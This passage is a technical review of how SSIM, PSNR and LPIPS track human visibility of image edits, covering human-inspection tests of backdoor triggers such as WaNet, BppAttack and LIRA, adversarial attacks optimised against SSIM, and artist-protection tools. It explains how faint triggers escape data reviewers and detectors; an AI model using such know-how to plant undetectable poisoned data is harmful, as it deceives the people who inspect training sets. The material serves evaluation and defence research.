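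Detection can also depend on how many images the attacker poisons, which does not affect the SSIM of any one image. Lin and colleagues tested IU against the detector IBD-PSC and measured the chance that the detector rates a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. This chance was 0.27 when they poisoned 0.16% of the training images, 0.75 at 0.39% and 0.65 at 0.62%.

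## Experiments in which people inspected poisoned images

Several researchers who designed backdoor triggers have asked volunteers to find the images that contain them. This task is closer to inspecting training data than grading image damage is, because a volunteer, like an inspector, can miss a poisoned image or flag a clean one.

### The WaNet test and its repeats

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) introduced the test that later papers reused. Nguyen and Tran report that their warp trigger moves its control points by half a pixel on average along each axis. They picked 25 road signs at random from the GTSRB collection, made a poisoned copy of each and mixed the copies with the originals. After learning how the attack works and what its effects look like, forty people labelled each of the 50 images as genuine or not. Nguyen and Tran tested four older triggers in the same way, collecting 2,000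 answers for each.

Wang, Zhai and Ma repeated the test with the same settings in *BppAttack* and added their own trigger. (This is Zhenting Wang, not the Zhou Wang who co-developed SSIM.) Their trigger reduces each colour channel from 256 levels to 32, because earlier research had found that people are insensitive to small changes in colour depth. It also uses dithering, which spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels to hide steps in smooth areas.

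The table gives the percentage of wrong answers in the original test and the repeat.

| Trigger | Poisoned images missed (original) | Clean images flagged (original) | All errors (original) | Poisoned images missed (repeat) | Clean images flagged (repeat) | All errors (repeat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Blended second picture | 1.4 | 10.1 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
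| Stripes (SIG) | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Fake reflection (ReFool) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 9.8 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 38.6 | 17.4 | 28.0 | 42.0 | 21.8 | 31.9 |
| Fewer colour levels (BppAttack) | – | – | – | 50.7 | 48.1 | 49.4 |

(The repeat's published total for WaNet is 30.9%, but its two error rates average 31.9%.)

The total error rate is the best guide to visibility, because someone who flags images at random gets half of all answers wrong, however often they flag. The share of poisoned images missed depends on how suspicious people are. Nguyen and Tran's participants missed 38.6% of the warped signs, and the paper reads too much into this figure when it calls it "not far away" from the 50% of random selection. Participants flagged 61.4% of the warped signs but only 17.4% of the clean ones. They were right 72% of the time, which means many of them could see the warp.

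Some warped signs were noticeable because a round sign was not quite round or a straight edge curved slightly. People know what shape a road sign should be, so the same warp may be harder to spot on a frog or a landscape.

The five older triggers ranked in the same order in the repeat as in the original, and the two totals for WaNet differed by at most four points. The order therefore doesn't seem to depend much on which signs or volunteers the researchers picked.

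*LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021) uses a neural network to generate a separate faint pattern for each picture. Forty people missed 60.8% of the poisoned signs and flagged 40.0% of the clean ones, a total error rate of 50.4%, which is close to pure guessing. The margin of error would be about two points if the 2,000 answers were independent, but it is wider because they come from only 40 people and 25 signs.

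BppAttack's result is stronger evidence than LIRA's, although their total error rates are nearly equal. Wang, Zhai and Ma also tested visible triggers in the BppAttack study, and people caught them, which suggests that the participants were paying attention. The LIRA paper lists error rates for older triggers that match Nguyen and Tran's to the last digit, so Doan and colleagues apparently copied them. If their participants saw only LIRA's images, careless clicking would have produced the same 50%.

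### Picking the poisoned image from a group

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents InvLBA, an attack on people who enlarge a small training set with pictures from an image generator. InvLBA inserts the trigger while the generator is making the picture. The experiment used a different task, in which twenty participants saw groups of one poisoned and four clean images and had to pick the poisoned one. They had been told what triggers typically look like. There were 200 groups from each of three image collections.

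Participants picked the wrong image 80.8% of the time for small photographs from CIFAR-10, 80.4% for larger ones from ImageNet and 79.5% for cars. Guessing would produce an error rate of 80%, so these rates are not comparable with WaNet's 28%, where guessing would produce 50%. If every participant judged all 200 groups, each rate is based on 4,000 answers and has a margin of error of just over one percentage point. The test included no visible trigger to confirm that participants were looking carefully.

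Xiang and colleagues also point out that generated images have their own flaws, which make triggers harder to identify. SSIM is awkward to apply to such an attack because there is no untouched original to compare against. The nearest substitute is the image the generator would have made without the trigger, but the two images could differ in harmless details that lower SSIM without making an inspector suspicious.

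*Megatron* (2024), which introduces a clean-label attack on vision transformers, describes two tests in which volunteers saw each poisoned image beside its clean version. In the first, they rated each pair's similarity from 1 ("very different") to 5 ("look exactly the same"), and more than half the poisoned images scored above 4.9. In the second, they had to pick the poisoned image, and for about half the images, fewer than 48% of the answers were correct.

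Picking the malicious image is a weak test of visibility by itself, because a volunteer may clearly see that two pictures differ in colour and still not know which is the original. The similarity ratings avoid this problem and suggest that the typical edit was very hard to see. However, both results describe the less visible half of the images, and an attacker who poisons hundreds of pictures also has to worry about the most visible ones.

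### Error rates beside SSIM

Nguyen and Tran do not report SSIM for the images they showed people, so the scores here come from *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), in which Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues measured ten backdoor attacks with the same set of metrics. Four of the triggers also appear in the BppAttack inspection test. The table lists their scores on two photograph collections, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, beside the total error rates on road signs.

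| Trigger | People's errors | SSIM, Tiny ImageNet | SSIM, Imagenette | PSNR, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended second picture | 4.7% | 0.81 | 0.697 | 20.0 dB |
| Patch | 5.0% | 0.96 | 0.981 | 26.0 dB |
| Warp (WaNet) | 31.9% | 0.93 | 0.981 | 33.3 dB |
| Fewer colour levels (BppAttack) | 49.4% | 0.99 | 0.983 | 40.6 dB |

SSIM and people's errors rank the four triggers in mostly the same order. On Tiny ImageNet, SSIM swaps the patch and the warp, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8 with people's errors. On Imagenette, those two tie in SSIM and the rest of the order matches. This is weak support for SSIM, because with only four triggers, one in six random orderings would reach 0.8 or more. PSNR and LPIPS match the human order on both collections, although on Tiny ImageNet the patch and the warp are only 0.05 dB apart in PSNR.

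The scores are far less useful than the ordering. On Imagenette, three triggers have SSIM scores between 0.981 and 0.983, yet people's error rates for them range from 5% to 49%. The patch and the blended picture are almost equally easy to find, but their SSIM scores differ by 0.28. A cut-off of 0.98 would class the patch as invisible, although participants in the repeat found it about 96% of the time.

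This comparison has serious limits because the people judged road signs, while the scores come from other images, and SSIM can change a great deal between datasets. Triggers with the same name can also differ in strength. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.784 for the Blend trigger, while Abad and colleagues report 0.495.

Even the BppAttack triggers may not be identical. Rounding to 32 levels leaves gaps of 8.2 levels, which gives a mean squared error of $8.2^2/12$, or 5.6, and a PSNR of 40.6 dB, exactly the published figure. The dithering that Wang, Zhai and Ma describe would raise the error by about a third, so Tajalli and colleagues probably scored a version without it.

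For two triggers, arithmetic gives approximate SSIM limits that apply to the road signs as well. As calculated earlier, SSIM stays at about 0.98 or higher for a 3 by 3 corner patch in a 32 by 32 image. For a 4 by 4 patch the figure is 0.97. Doan and colleagues limited LIRA's changes to 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is 1.3 levels out of 255, and outside nearly black areas the loss of SSIM in any window is at most

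$$\frac{1.3^2}{1.3^2/2 + 58.52} \approx 0.03$$

LIRA therefore also scores about 0.97 or more on these signs. A small corner patch and a pattern that people could not find would both pass a cut-off of 0.97. This supports using a high SSIM cut-off for faint changes spread over the picture but undermines using it for patches.

### What a data reviewer would catch

In the WaNet experiment, half the sign images carry a trigger, and the set also includes the clean original of each poisoned image. Both features make the task easier than real inspection, where poisoned images may be rare and the originals are usually missing.

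Tajalli and colleagues found that poisoning 0.3% of the Tiny ImageNet training data was enough for a patch to succeed 94% of the time. A reviewer who looks at 100 random images from such a set has a 26% chance of seeing at least one poisoned image. Even an obvious patch would go undetected in about three in four of these checks, unless the false labels revealed it.

The BppAttack trigger succeeded less than 5% of the time at that poisoning rate. To reach 98% success, it needed 5% of the data to be poisoned. The same reviewer would then see about five poisoned images but, judging by the inspection test, would not recognise them as poisoned.

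False alarms would also be a problem. If 30 images in a set of 10,000 had the WaNet warp, reviewers who performed like Nguyen and Tran's participants would flag about 18 of the warped images and more than 1,700 clean ones. After so many false alarms, they would probably become less suspicious and miss more of the warps.

Which images people inspect also matters. Nguyen and Tran assumed that the attacker trains the model and hands it over, so the customer never sees the poisoned training data. Their test is therefore more relevant to someone checking the images fed to the model in use. Some attacks use a weaker trigger in training than afterwards. For Narcissus, a clean-label attack, Tajalli and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.818 on the CIFAR-10 training images and 0.532 on the images that later activate the backdoor. Researchers have to specify which of these images they scored or showed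 to people.

In all these tests, the inventors of the attack also briefed the inspectors. This is a conflict of interest, because a vague briefing raises the error rate and makes the new trigger look better. The tests were also small, with 20 to 40 participants in those that reused or adapted the WaNet design. Nguyen and Tran's models used road signs of only 32 by 32 pixels, but their account of the test omits how large the pictures appeared on screen and how long people could look, both of which could change the result considerably. None of the tests used professional data reviewers, who might benefit from their experience but would also have to inspect far more than 50 pictures.

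### Edits that protect artists and photographs

People who edit their own pictures to disrupt an AI model have a different reason to care about visibility, because they want their work to remain attractive. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), a tool that makes it harder for image generators to copy an artist's style, uses LPIPS to limit its edits. In the paper's survey of 1,156 artists, over 92% found the edits small enough not to disrupt the value of their art, and over 88% said they would like to use the tool.

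The survey is much larger than the trigger tests, but it measures whether artists accept the edit. An artist may see a faint texture on a painting and still accept it in exchange for protection. The 92% is therefore not the share of people who failed to notice the change, and it does not show that an LPIPS limit marks the threshold of visibility.

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-I2V*, designed a similar protection to stop video generators from animating photographs. One step edits only the two colour channels of the L\*a\*b\* colour space, which keeps lightness (L\*) separate. A second step changes the picture's broad, smooth components. Their edited images had an SSIM of 0.80, the lowest of six protection methods; the other five scored between 0.82 and 0.86. Their PSNR of 32.2 dB was the second lowest, but their LPIPS of 0.200 was third best.

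Vu and colleagues argue that SSIM and PSNR unfairly penalise subtle colour changes, because people hardly notice these changes but they alter many pixel values and so lower both scores. They did not test this on people.

The argument is plausible for PSNR, which weights errors in all colour channels equally. It is less convincing for SSIM, whose usual greyscale version tends to give images with altered colours too high a score. A low score suggests that Vu and colleagues computed SSIM on the colour channels or that their edit also changed brightness.

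The algorithm's second step could well have erased fine texture. As printed, it keeps only the lowest 25% of the picture's frequency components and then limits the change in each colour value to 16 levels, which would remove fine texture fainter than 16 levels. If a window with a variance of 64 loses all its texture, its SSIM falls to $58.52/(64+58.52)$, or 0.48. Viewers might notice that loss as blur, in which case the low score would be partly justified.

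Other experiments do not settle how noticeable the colour changes are. The colour-changing attacks in SCOOTER were easy to notice, but they could make much larger changes. A direct test would show people two sets of photographs edited under the same pixel limit, one changed only in colour and the other in lightness. If people noticed the colour edits less often even though their SSIM or PSNR was lower, Vu and colleagues would be right.

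## Tests that optimise an image against the index

Some attack programs calculate SSIM while they create an edit and adjust the edit to raise its score. The final score partly reflects this search, so it is weaker evidence about what people see than the same score on an edit that was not tuned for SSIM. How much weaker depends on which visible changes can still score well and whether the search finds them.

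### The images that an SSIM limit allows

An SSIM limit usually has the form

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x') \ge 1-\epsilon^2$$

so $\epsilon = 0.1$ sets a minimum score of 0.99. Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021), in *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, write it this way because the square root of the loss behaves roughly like a distance.

A pixel-norm limit allows the same size of edit on every picture, but an SSIM limit allows larger edits where local contrast is higher. If the local brightness stays the same, a minimum SSIM of 0.99 allows noise of about 0.8 levels in a flat window, 4.3 levels where the variance is 900, and 8.6 levels where it is 3,600.

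For one window with an unchanged mean, the allowed images form the ball that Brunet and colleagues described. Let $\tilde x$ and $\tilde x'$ be the two windows minus their means, and $n$ the number of pixels. Then

$$\|\tilde x' - \eta\,\tilde x\|^2 \le (\eta^2-1)\|\tilde x\|^2 + \eta\,\epsilon^2 n\,C_2, \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{1-\epsilon^2}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the centre is a copy of the original with 1% more contrast, and the radius is about 14% of $\|\tilde x\|$ if $C_2$ is negligible. (Pochimireddy and colleagues print $\eta^2$ instead of $\eta^2-1$, which would allow a picture with no contrast left. Their high published scores suggest that their program used the correct radius.)

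The full index is harder to handle because it multiplies this factor by the luminance factor and averages the result over many windows. The set of allowed images is then not convex, meaning that the average of two allowed images may not be allowed. For example, if the original is a flat grey picture made of 100 separate windows and the mean SSIM must be at least 0.99, a copy with noise of ±30 levels in any one window passes with 0.991. Averaging two such copies, with the noise in different windows, leaves noise of ±15 levels in both windows and lowers the score to 0.984, which is below the limit.

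Optimising an edit is harder under an SSIM limit than under a pixel-norm limit. If an edit exceeds a pixel-norm limit, a program can use a simple formula to move it to the nearest allowed edit, but SSIM has no such formula. The mean SSIM score can also understate how visible an edit is. The loss in a window levels off as the damage gets worse, so a program can raise the mean score by concentrating the damage in a few windows, where people may notice it more easily.

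Pochimireddy and colleagues avoid the difficulty by setting separate limits on the luminance factor and on the combined contrast and structure factor. Their formulas treat the whole picture as one window, which is much less strict. In a picture with an overall variance of 3,600, a minimum of 0.99 would allow a mean squared error of 73. If all of that error fell in a clear sky covering a tenth of the picture, the noise there would be about 27 levels. In one published example, the limits guarantee a whole-picture score of 0.985, but the edited digit has an SSIM of 0.95.

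### Attacks that use SSIM as a limit or a guide

The best argument for an SSIM limit comes from Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked networks hardened against small pixel changes, so the edits had to be fairly large. In one example, they edited a handwritten 3 with the elastic-net attack, which limits pixel norms. They then used a version of their own attack that starts from the elastic-net result and applies SSIM limits.

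| Edit | Sum of absolute changes ($L_1$) | $L_2$ norm | Largest change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 10.95 | 2.69 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| SSIM-limited | 10.88 | 2.67 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

The pixel norms are almost equal, but the elastic-net digit is nearly unrecognisable and the other is easy to read.

On CIFAR-10, edits limited to 20 levels per pixel made some pictures of aeroplanes and deer look like a frog, a dog and a bird. Hameed and György judged that an SSIM of about 0.7 was enough to keep the class recognisable. Against the strongest defence they tested, 4.5% of the successful elastic-net edits scored below 0.7, compared with 0.65% for their SSIM-limited attack. When they required a score of at least 0.9, their attack succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than elastic net.

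These results are about recognising the object, which is much easier than noticing an edit. When Hameed and György inspected their own CIFAR-10 images, they found that even changes with an SSIM of 0.95 or more were "not truly imperceptible".

In *Perceptual quality-preserving black-box attack against deep learning image classifiers*, Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues (2019) describe PQP, an attack that changes only pixels to which SSIM is less sensitive. They counted an image as a failure if its SSIM fell below 0.95. An earlier version of PQP won a 2018 face-recognition contest in which entrants had to alter photographs imperceptibly, and the organisers enforced this with the same minimum SSIM.

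A variant of the face test used a minimum PSNR of 30 dB instead of the SSIM limit. Nearly every attack then succeeded, which makes the average scores easier to compare. VIF (visual information fidelity) is another full-reference metric, and higher scores are better. PIQE, like BRISQUE, needs no original image, and lower scores are better for both.

| Attack | Success | SSIM | PSNR | VIF | BRISQUE | PIQE |
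|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.0% | 0.949 | 37.6 dB | 5.45 | 30.2 | 23.2 |
| IFD | 99.2% | 0.944 | 37.3 dB | 6.75 | 30.3 | 22.4 |
| NAttack | 90.9% | 0.940 | 35.7 dB | 6.70 | 30.4 | 22.5 |
| IGE-QR-RG | 98.4% | 0.878 | 33.6 dB | 5.79 | 29.7 | 17.2 |
| PQP | 99.6% | 0.965 | 35.4 dB | 6.19 | 35.0 | 14.8 |

PQP, which is guided by SSIM, has the best SSIM and PIQE scores. It also has the worst BRISQUE score, and its squared error is more than 50% higher than that of I-FGSM or IFD. Since PSNR predicted people's ratings of adversarial images better than SSIM did, it isn't clear that viewers would prefer PQP's images. In the examples they inspected, Gragnaniello and colleagues saw odd patterns and colours in flat areas with every attack except PQP. On a harder portrait, PQP also left visible distortion, though the picture still looked natural.

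Their tuning experiment shows the effect of the guide more directly. As they narrowed the choice of pixels from all of them to the 66% and then the 33% to which SSIM was least sensitive, the average SSIM rose from 0.968 to 0.976 and then 0.981, while the average PSNR fell from 39.4 dB to 38.6 and then 37.7. These averages cover only successful edits, and the success rate rose from 72% to 98%, so the later averages probably include harder pictures. That could explain some of the fall in PSNR but not the rise in SSIM, because harder pictures should lower SSIM too.

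Pochimireddy and colleagues compared attacks on ImageNet at the same average PSNR, about 65 dB. Their SSIM-limited attack changed the classifier's answer on practically every image, while four pixel-norm attacks did so on 48% to 74%. PSNR is hardly an independent check on this result because, for a single window with a fixed mean, their SSIM limit is nearly an $L_2$ limit scaled to the picture's contrast. Their program also stops as soon as the answer changes, whereas an attack with a fixed step size may edit easy images more than necessary. A PSNR of 65 dB corresponds to a typical change of 0.14 of a pixel level, and rounding to whole levels when saving the picture could erase much of it.

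In *DASH*, Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025) blend the results of ten existing attacks, using training that penalises both the classifier's confidence in the correct answer and the loss of SSIM. They note that a program can't strictly clip an image to an SSIM limit, so the penalty encourages a high score but doesn't guarantee one. A researcher can still discard low-scoring images afterwards.

On one hardened CIFAR-100 model, DASH succeeded 99.8% of the time with an SSIM of 0.944, averaged over tests with and without extra defences. AdvAD, a recent attack designed to be hard to see, succeeded 79.1% of the time with an SSIM of 0.832. But a carefully tuned version of the 2016 Carlini–Wagner attack, which penalises the $L_2$ norm, had a higher SSIM than DASH on four of the seven models. On the three CIFAR-10 models, its SSIM was about 0.95, against 0.93 to 0.94 for DASH. DASH had better LPIPS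 scores on those three and withstood the extra defences much better, so its SSIM may be lower because its edits are stronger.

Nafi and colleagues also replaced SSIM with LPIPS in the training target. SSIM got worse, as one might expect (0.923 instead of 0.944), but so did LPIPS (0.0155 instead of 0.0139). This may be because the SSIM loss (1 − SSIM) was about four times as large as the LPIPS distance, so at similar weights the LPIPS penalty would have had less influence.

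### Limits on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS together

An attacker can also require good scores on several metrics. In 2023, Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Color Backdoor*, did this for a trigger that shifts the colour of every pixel by the same amount. Their search adds a penalty if the average PSNR or SSIM is too low or the average LPIPS too high:

$$e_1=\max(0,\lambda_1-\mathrm{PSNR}),\quad e_2=\max(0,\lambda_2-\mathrm{SSIM}),\quad e_3=\max(0,\mathrm{LPIPS}-\lambda_3)$$

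A candidate that meets all three limits always ranks above one that doesn't. The main paper does not give the values of $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$, so readers can't tell how strict the limits were.

SSIM probably contributes little here, because it barely changes under a uniform shift in pixel values. Adding 20 levels to all three channels of a mid-grey area leaves SSIM at 0.99 but lowers PSNR to 22.1 dB, so any reasonable PSNR limit would rule out the change first. PSNR also dominates the penalty. Jiang and colleagues weight each violation by its share of the total, to balance the metrics. If the average PSNR is 2 dB too low and the other two metrics miss their limits by 0.1 each, PSNR contributes 1.8 to the penalty and the others contribute 0.005 each.

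The limits seem to have improved the images, since the examples made without them look less realistic. The paper's evidence for naturalness is a set of sample images. The limits apply to averages over the poisoned images, so an individual image can fall outside them.

### Maximum differentiation

Attackers search for images that fool a classifier and use SSIM only as a constraint. In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008), two of SSIM's designers, proposed a search that tests the metrics themselves. A program holds the score of one model of perception fixed while making another's as high and as low as possible, then repeats the search with the models swapped. People look at the resulting pairs of images, and the better model is the one whose highest- and lowest-scoring images are easier to tell apart.

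Wang and Simoncelli's demonstration page (2007) illustrates the method with mean squared error (MSE) and SSIM. At a fixed MSE, the program produces one image with the highest possible SSIM and one with the lowest. If people easily see which is worse, SSIM measures something that MSE does not. The reverse search holds SSIM fixed and finds the images with the highest and lowest MSE. If the difference between those images is obvious, SSIM also fails to measure something that people can see.

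Simple arithmetic can illustrate both kinds of pair, although a real search would find more extreme ones. If a picture is half flat and half strongly textured (variance 900), noise with an overall MSE of 16 gives a mean SSIM of 0.99 when it is all in the textured half and 0.82 when it is all in the flat half. PSNR is 36.1 dB in both cases, although the noise is probably much easier to see in the flat half. The reverse comparison holds SSIM at 0.98 on a mid-grey area. Noise of 1.1 levels gives that score with an MSE of 1.2, and brightening the whole area by 29 levels gives it with an MSE of 818. A viewer with the original beside the edited picture would easily see the brightening.

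The method needs few human judgements. According to *Derivatives and inverse of cascaded linear+nonlinear neural models*, it replaces thousands of individual measurements with a single visual experiment. The judgements are also more informative than ratings of a fixed collection, because the program searches for the images on which the two models' predictions differ most.

Beating MSE shows only that SSIM is the better of the two models, not that a high SSIM score guarantees an invisible edit. The search that holds SSIM constant is a more useful test of that. If a researcher holds it at 0.98 and finds an image that anyone can tell from the original, then 0.98 is not a safe cut-off. If the search finds no such image, the cut-off becomes more credible, although a better program might still find one.

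### Faint changes that reverse a metric's judgement

In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) tested whether faint changes to an image can make the metrics rank it wrongly. They used 12,227 sets from the forced-choice data behind LPIPS, each containing an original and two distorted versions. In every set, all viewers had chosen the same version as closer to the original. They then altered that version slightly until the metric ranked it as the less similar one.

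The table shows how often each attack succeeded when the metric had at first agreed with the viewers. PGD takes several small steps and can change a colour value by at most 3.8 levels. FGSM takes one step of at most 6.4 levels. The one-pixel attack can change a single pixel by any amount.

| Metric | Sets where it agreed with people | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by FGSM | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
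| $L_2$ norm | 9,750 | 24% | 39% | 43% |
| SSIM | 9,883 | 54% | 70% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 11,303 | 78% | 64% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 10,976 | 88% | 77% | 66% |
| DISTS | 11,158 | 21% | 27% | 67% |

The two versions of LPIPS take their features from the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG. LPIPS agreed with viewers more often than SSIM did but was easier to mislead with PGD or a single-pixel edit. The PGD edits that misled SSIM had an average root-mean-square error of only 1.8 levels.

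The one-pixel attack is a weak test of SSIM because a single pixel can change the score only slightly. The pictures were 64 by 64 pixels, so with an unpadded 11 by 11 window, one pixel affects at most 121 of 2,916 windows, or 4%. This can lower the score by only about 0.04, while the scores of the two distorted versions differed by 0.114 on average.

Ghildyal and Liu also tested edits made without access to the metric under test. They warped pictures to mislead LPIPS (AlexNet) and kept 2,726 edits that they considered strictly imperceptible. These reversed only 4% of SSIM's correct judgements. After 20 steps of added noise, the edits reversed 26% of correct judgements for SSIM, 43% for LPIPS (VGG) and 12% for the $L_2$ norm.

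They judged how faint the changes were from the pixel error and by eye. This is reasonable for changes of one or two levels, but a single strongly altered pixel may well be visible in a smooth area of such a small picture.

The more important limitation for attack papers is that Ghildyal and Liu made metrics exaggerate faint changes, whereas an attack paper that relies on a high SSIM risks the opposite error, a visible change that scores well. Ghildyal and Liu's reversal rates don't measure that risk, but the fixed-SSIM search does, as does the test in which Liu, Zhou and colleagues raised the score of their own trained metric by adding a pattern to noisy images.

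An attack on a classifier can also disturb LPIPS, even when LPIPS isn't the target. appliedAI, a German AI organisation, compared successful attacks on a VGG classifier with control images made by adding patterns from attacks on other pictures. VGG-based LPIPS distances were larger for the real attacks than for the controls. When LPIPS used AlexNet instead, the gap nearly vanished for a standard pixel-limited attack but remained for attacks that move brightness between pixels. With a very small limit, one of these brightness-moving attacks had smaller distances than its controls. The controls aren't perfect, since a pattern made for one picture may be more visible on another. A paper that reports LPIPS should at least avoid basing it on a network similar to the one it attacked.

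### SSIM as a limit and SSIM as evidence

A limit can improve an attack's pictures without proving that people fail to notice the edits. The studies that used SSIM in the search support their claims about appearance with metrics and pictures:

| Study | Use of SSIM | Evidence about appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Gragnaniello and colleagues | Guide, with a minimum of 0.95 | SSIM, four other metrics and the researchers' own inspection |
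| Hameed and György | Limit | SSIM and the researchers' own inspection |
| Pochimireddy and colleagues | Limit | SSIM, PSNR and sample pictures |
| Nafi and colleagues | Part of the training target | SSIM, LPIPS, FID and sample pictures |
| Jiang and colleagues | Limit, alongside PSNR and LPIPS | Sample pictures |

Hameed and György's two digits support using an SSIM limit instead of a loose pixel norm. The SSIM limit also restricts noise in smooth areas, where people see it most easily. These advantages matter most for large edits, which people are likely to notice anyway.

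The resulting score is weaker evidence because part of a high score is luck. If a metric has correlation $r$ with people's ratings and a researcher picks an edit whose score is $z$ standard deviations above average, the expected rating is only $rz$ standard deviations above average. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 for SSIM, so a score 2.5 standard deviations above average predicts a rating 2.1 standard deviations above average. Fazlija and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 for one colour attack, so the same score predicts a rating only 0.2 standard deviations above average.

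An optimiser can do more harm than this rule suggests, because it can produce images unlike any in the collection used to measure the correlation, and for those images the correlation may be much lower. This doesn't always happen. PQP's inventors found its images more natural than those of rival methods, and the SSIM loss can still steer a search away from glaring noise.

A paper that optimises SSIM should therefore treat the score as a setting of the attack, like the PSNR limit in IU, and use other evidence to show that the edit is hard to see. A second metric helps only if it measures something different, and PSNR and SSIM both depend on the same squared error. The most convincing check would be to test whether viewers can detect the edit, including in the worst-looking images above the limit, since a few sample pictures may show only the best results.
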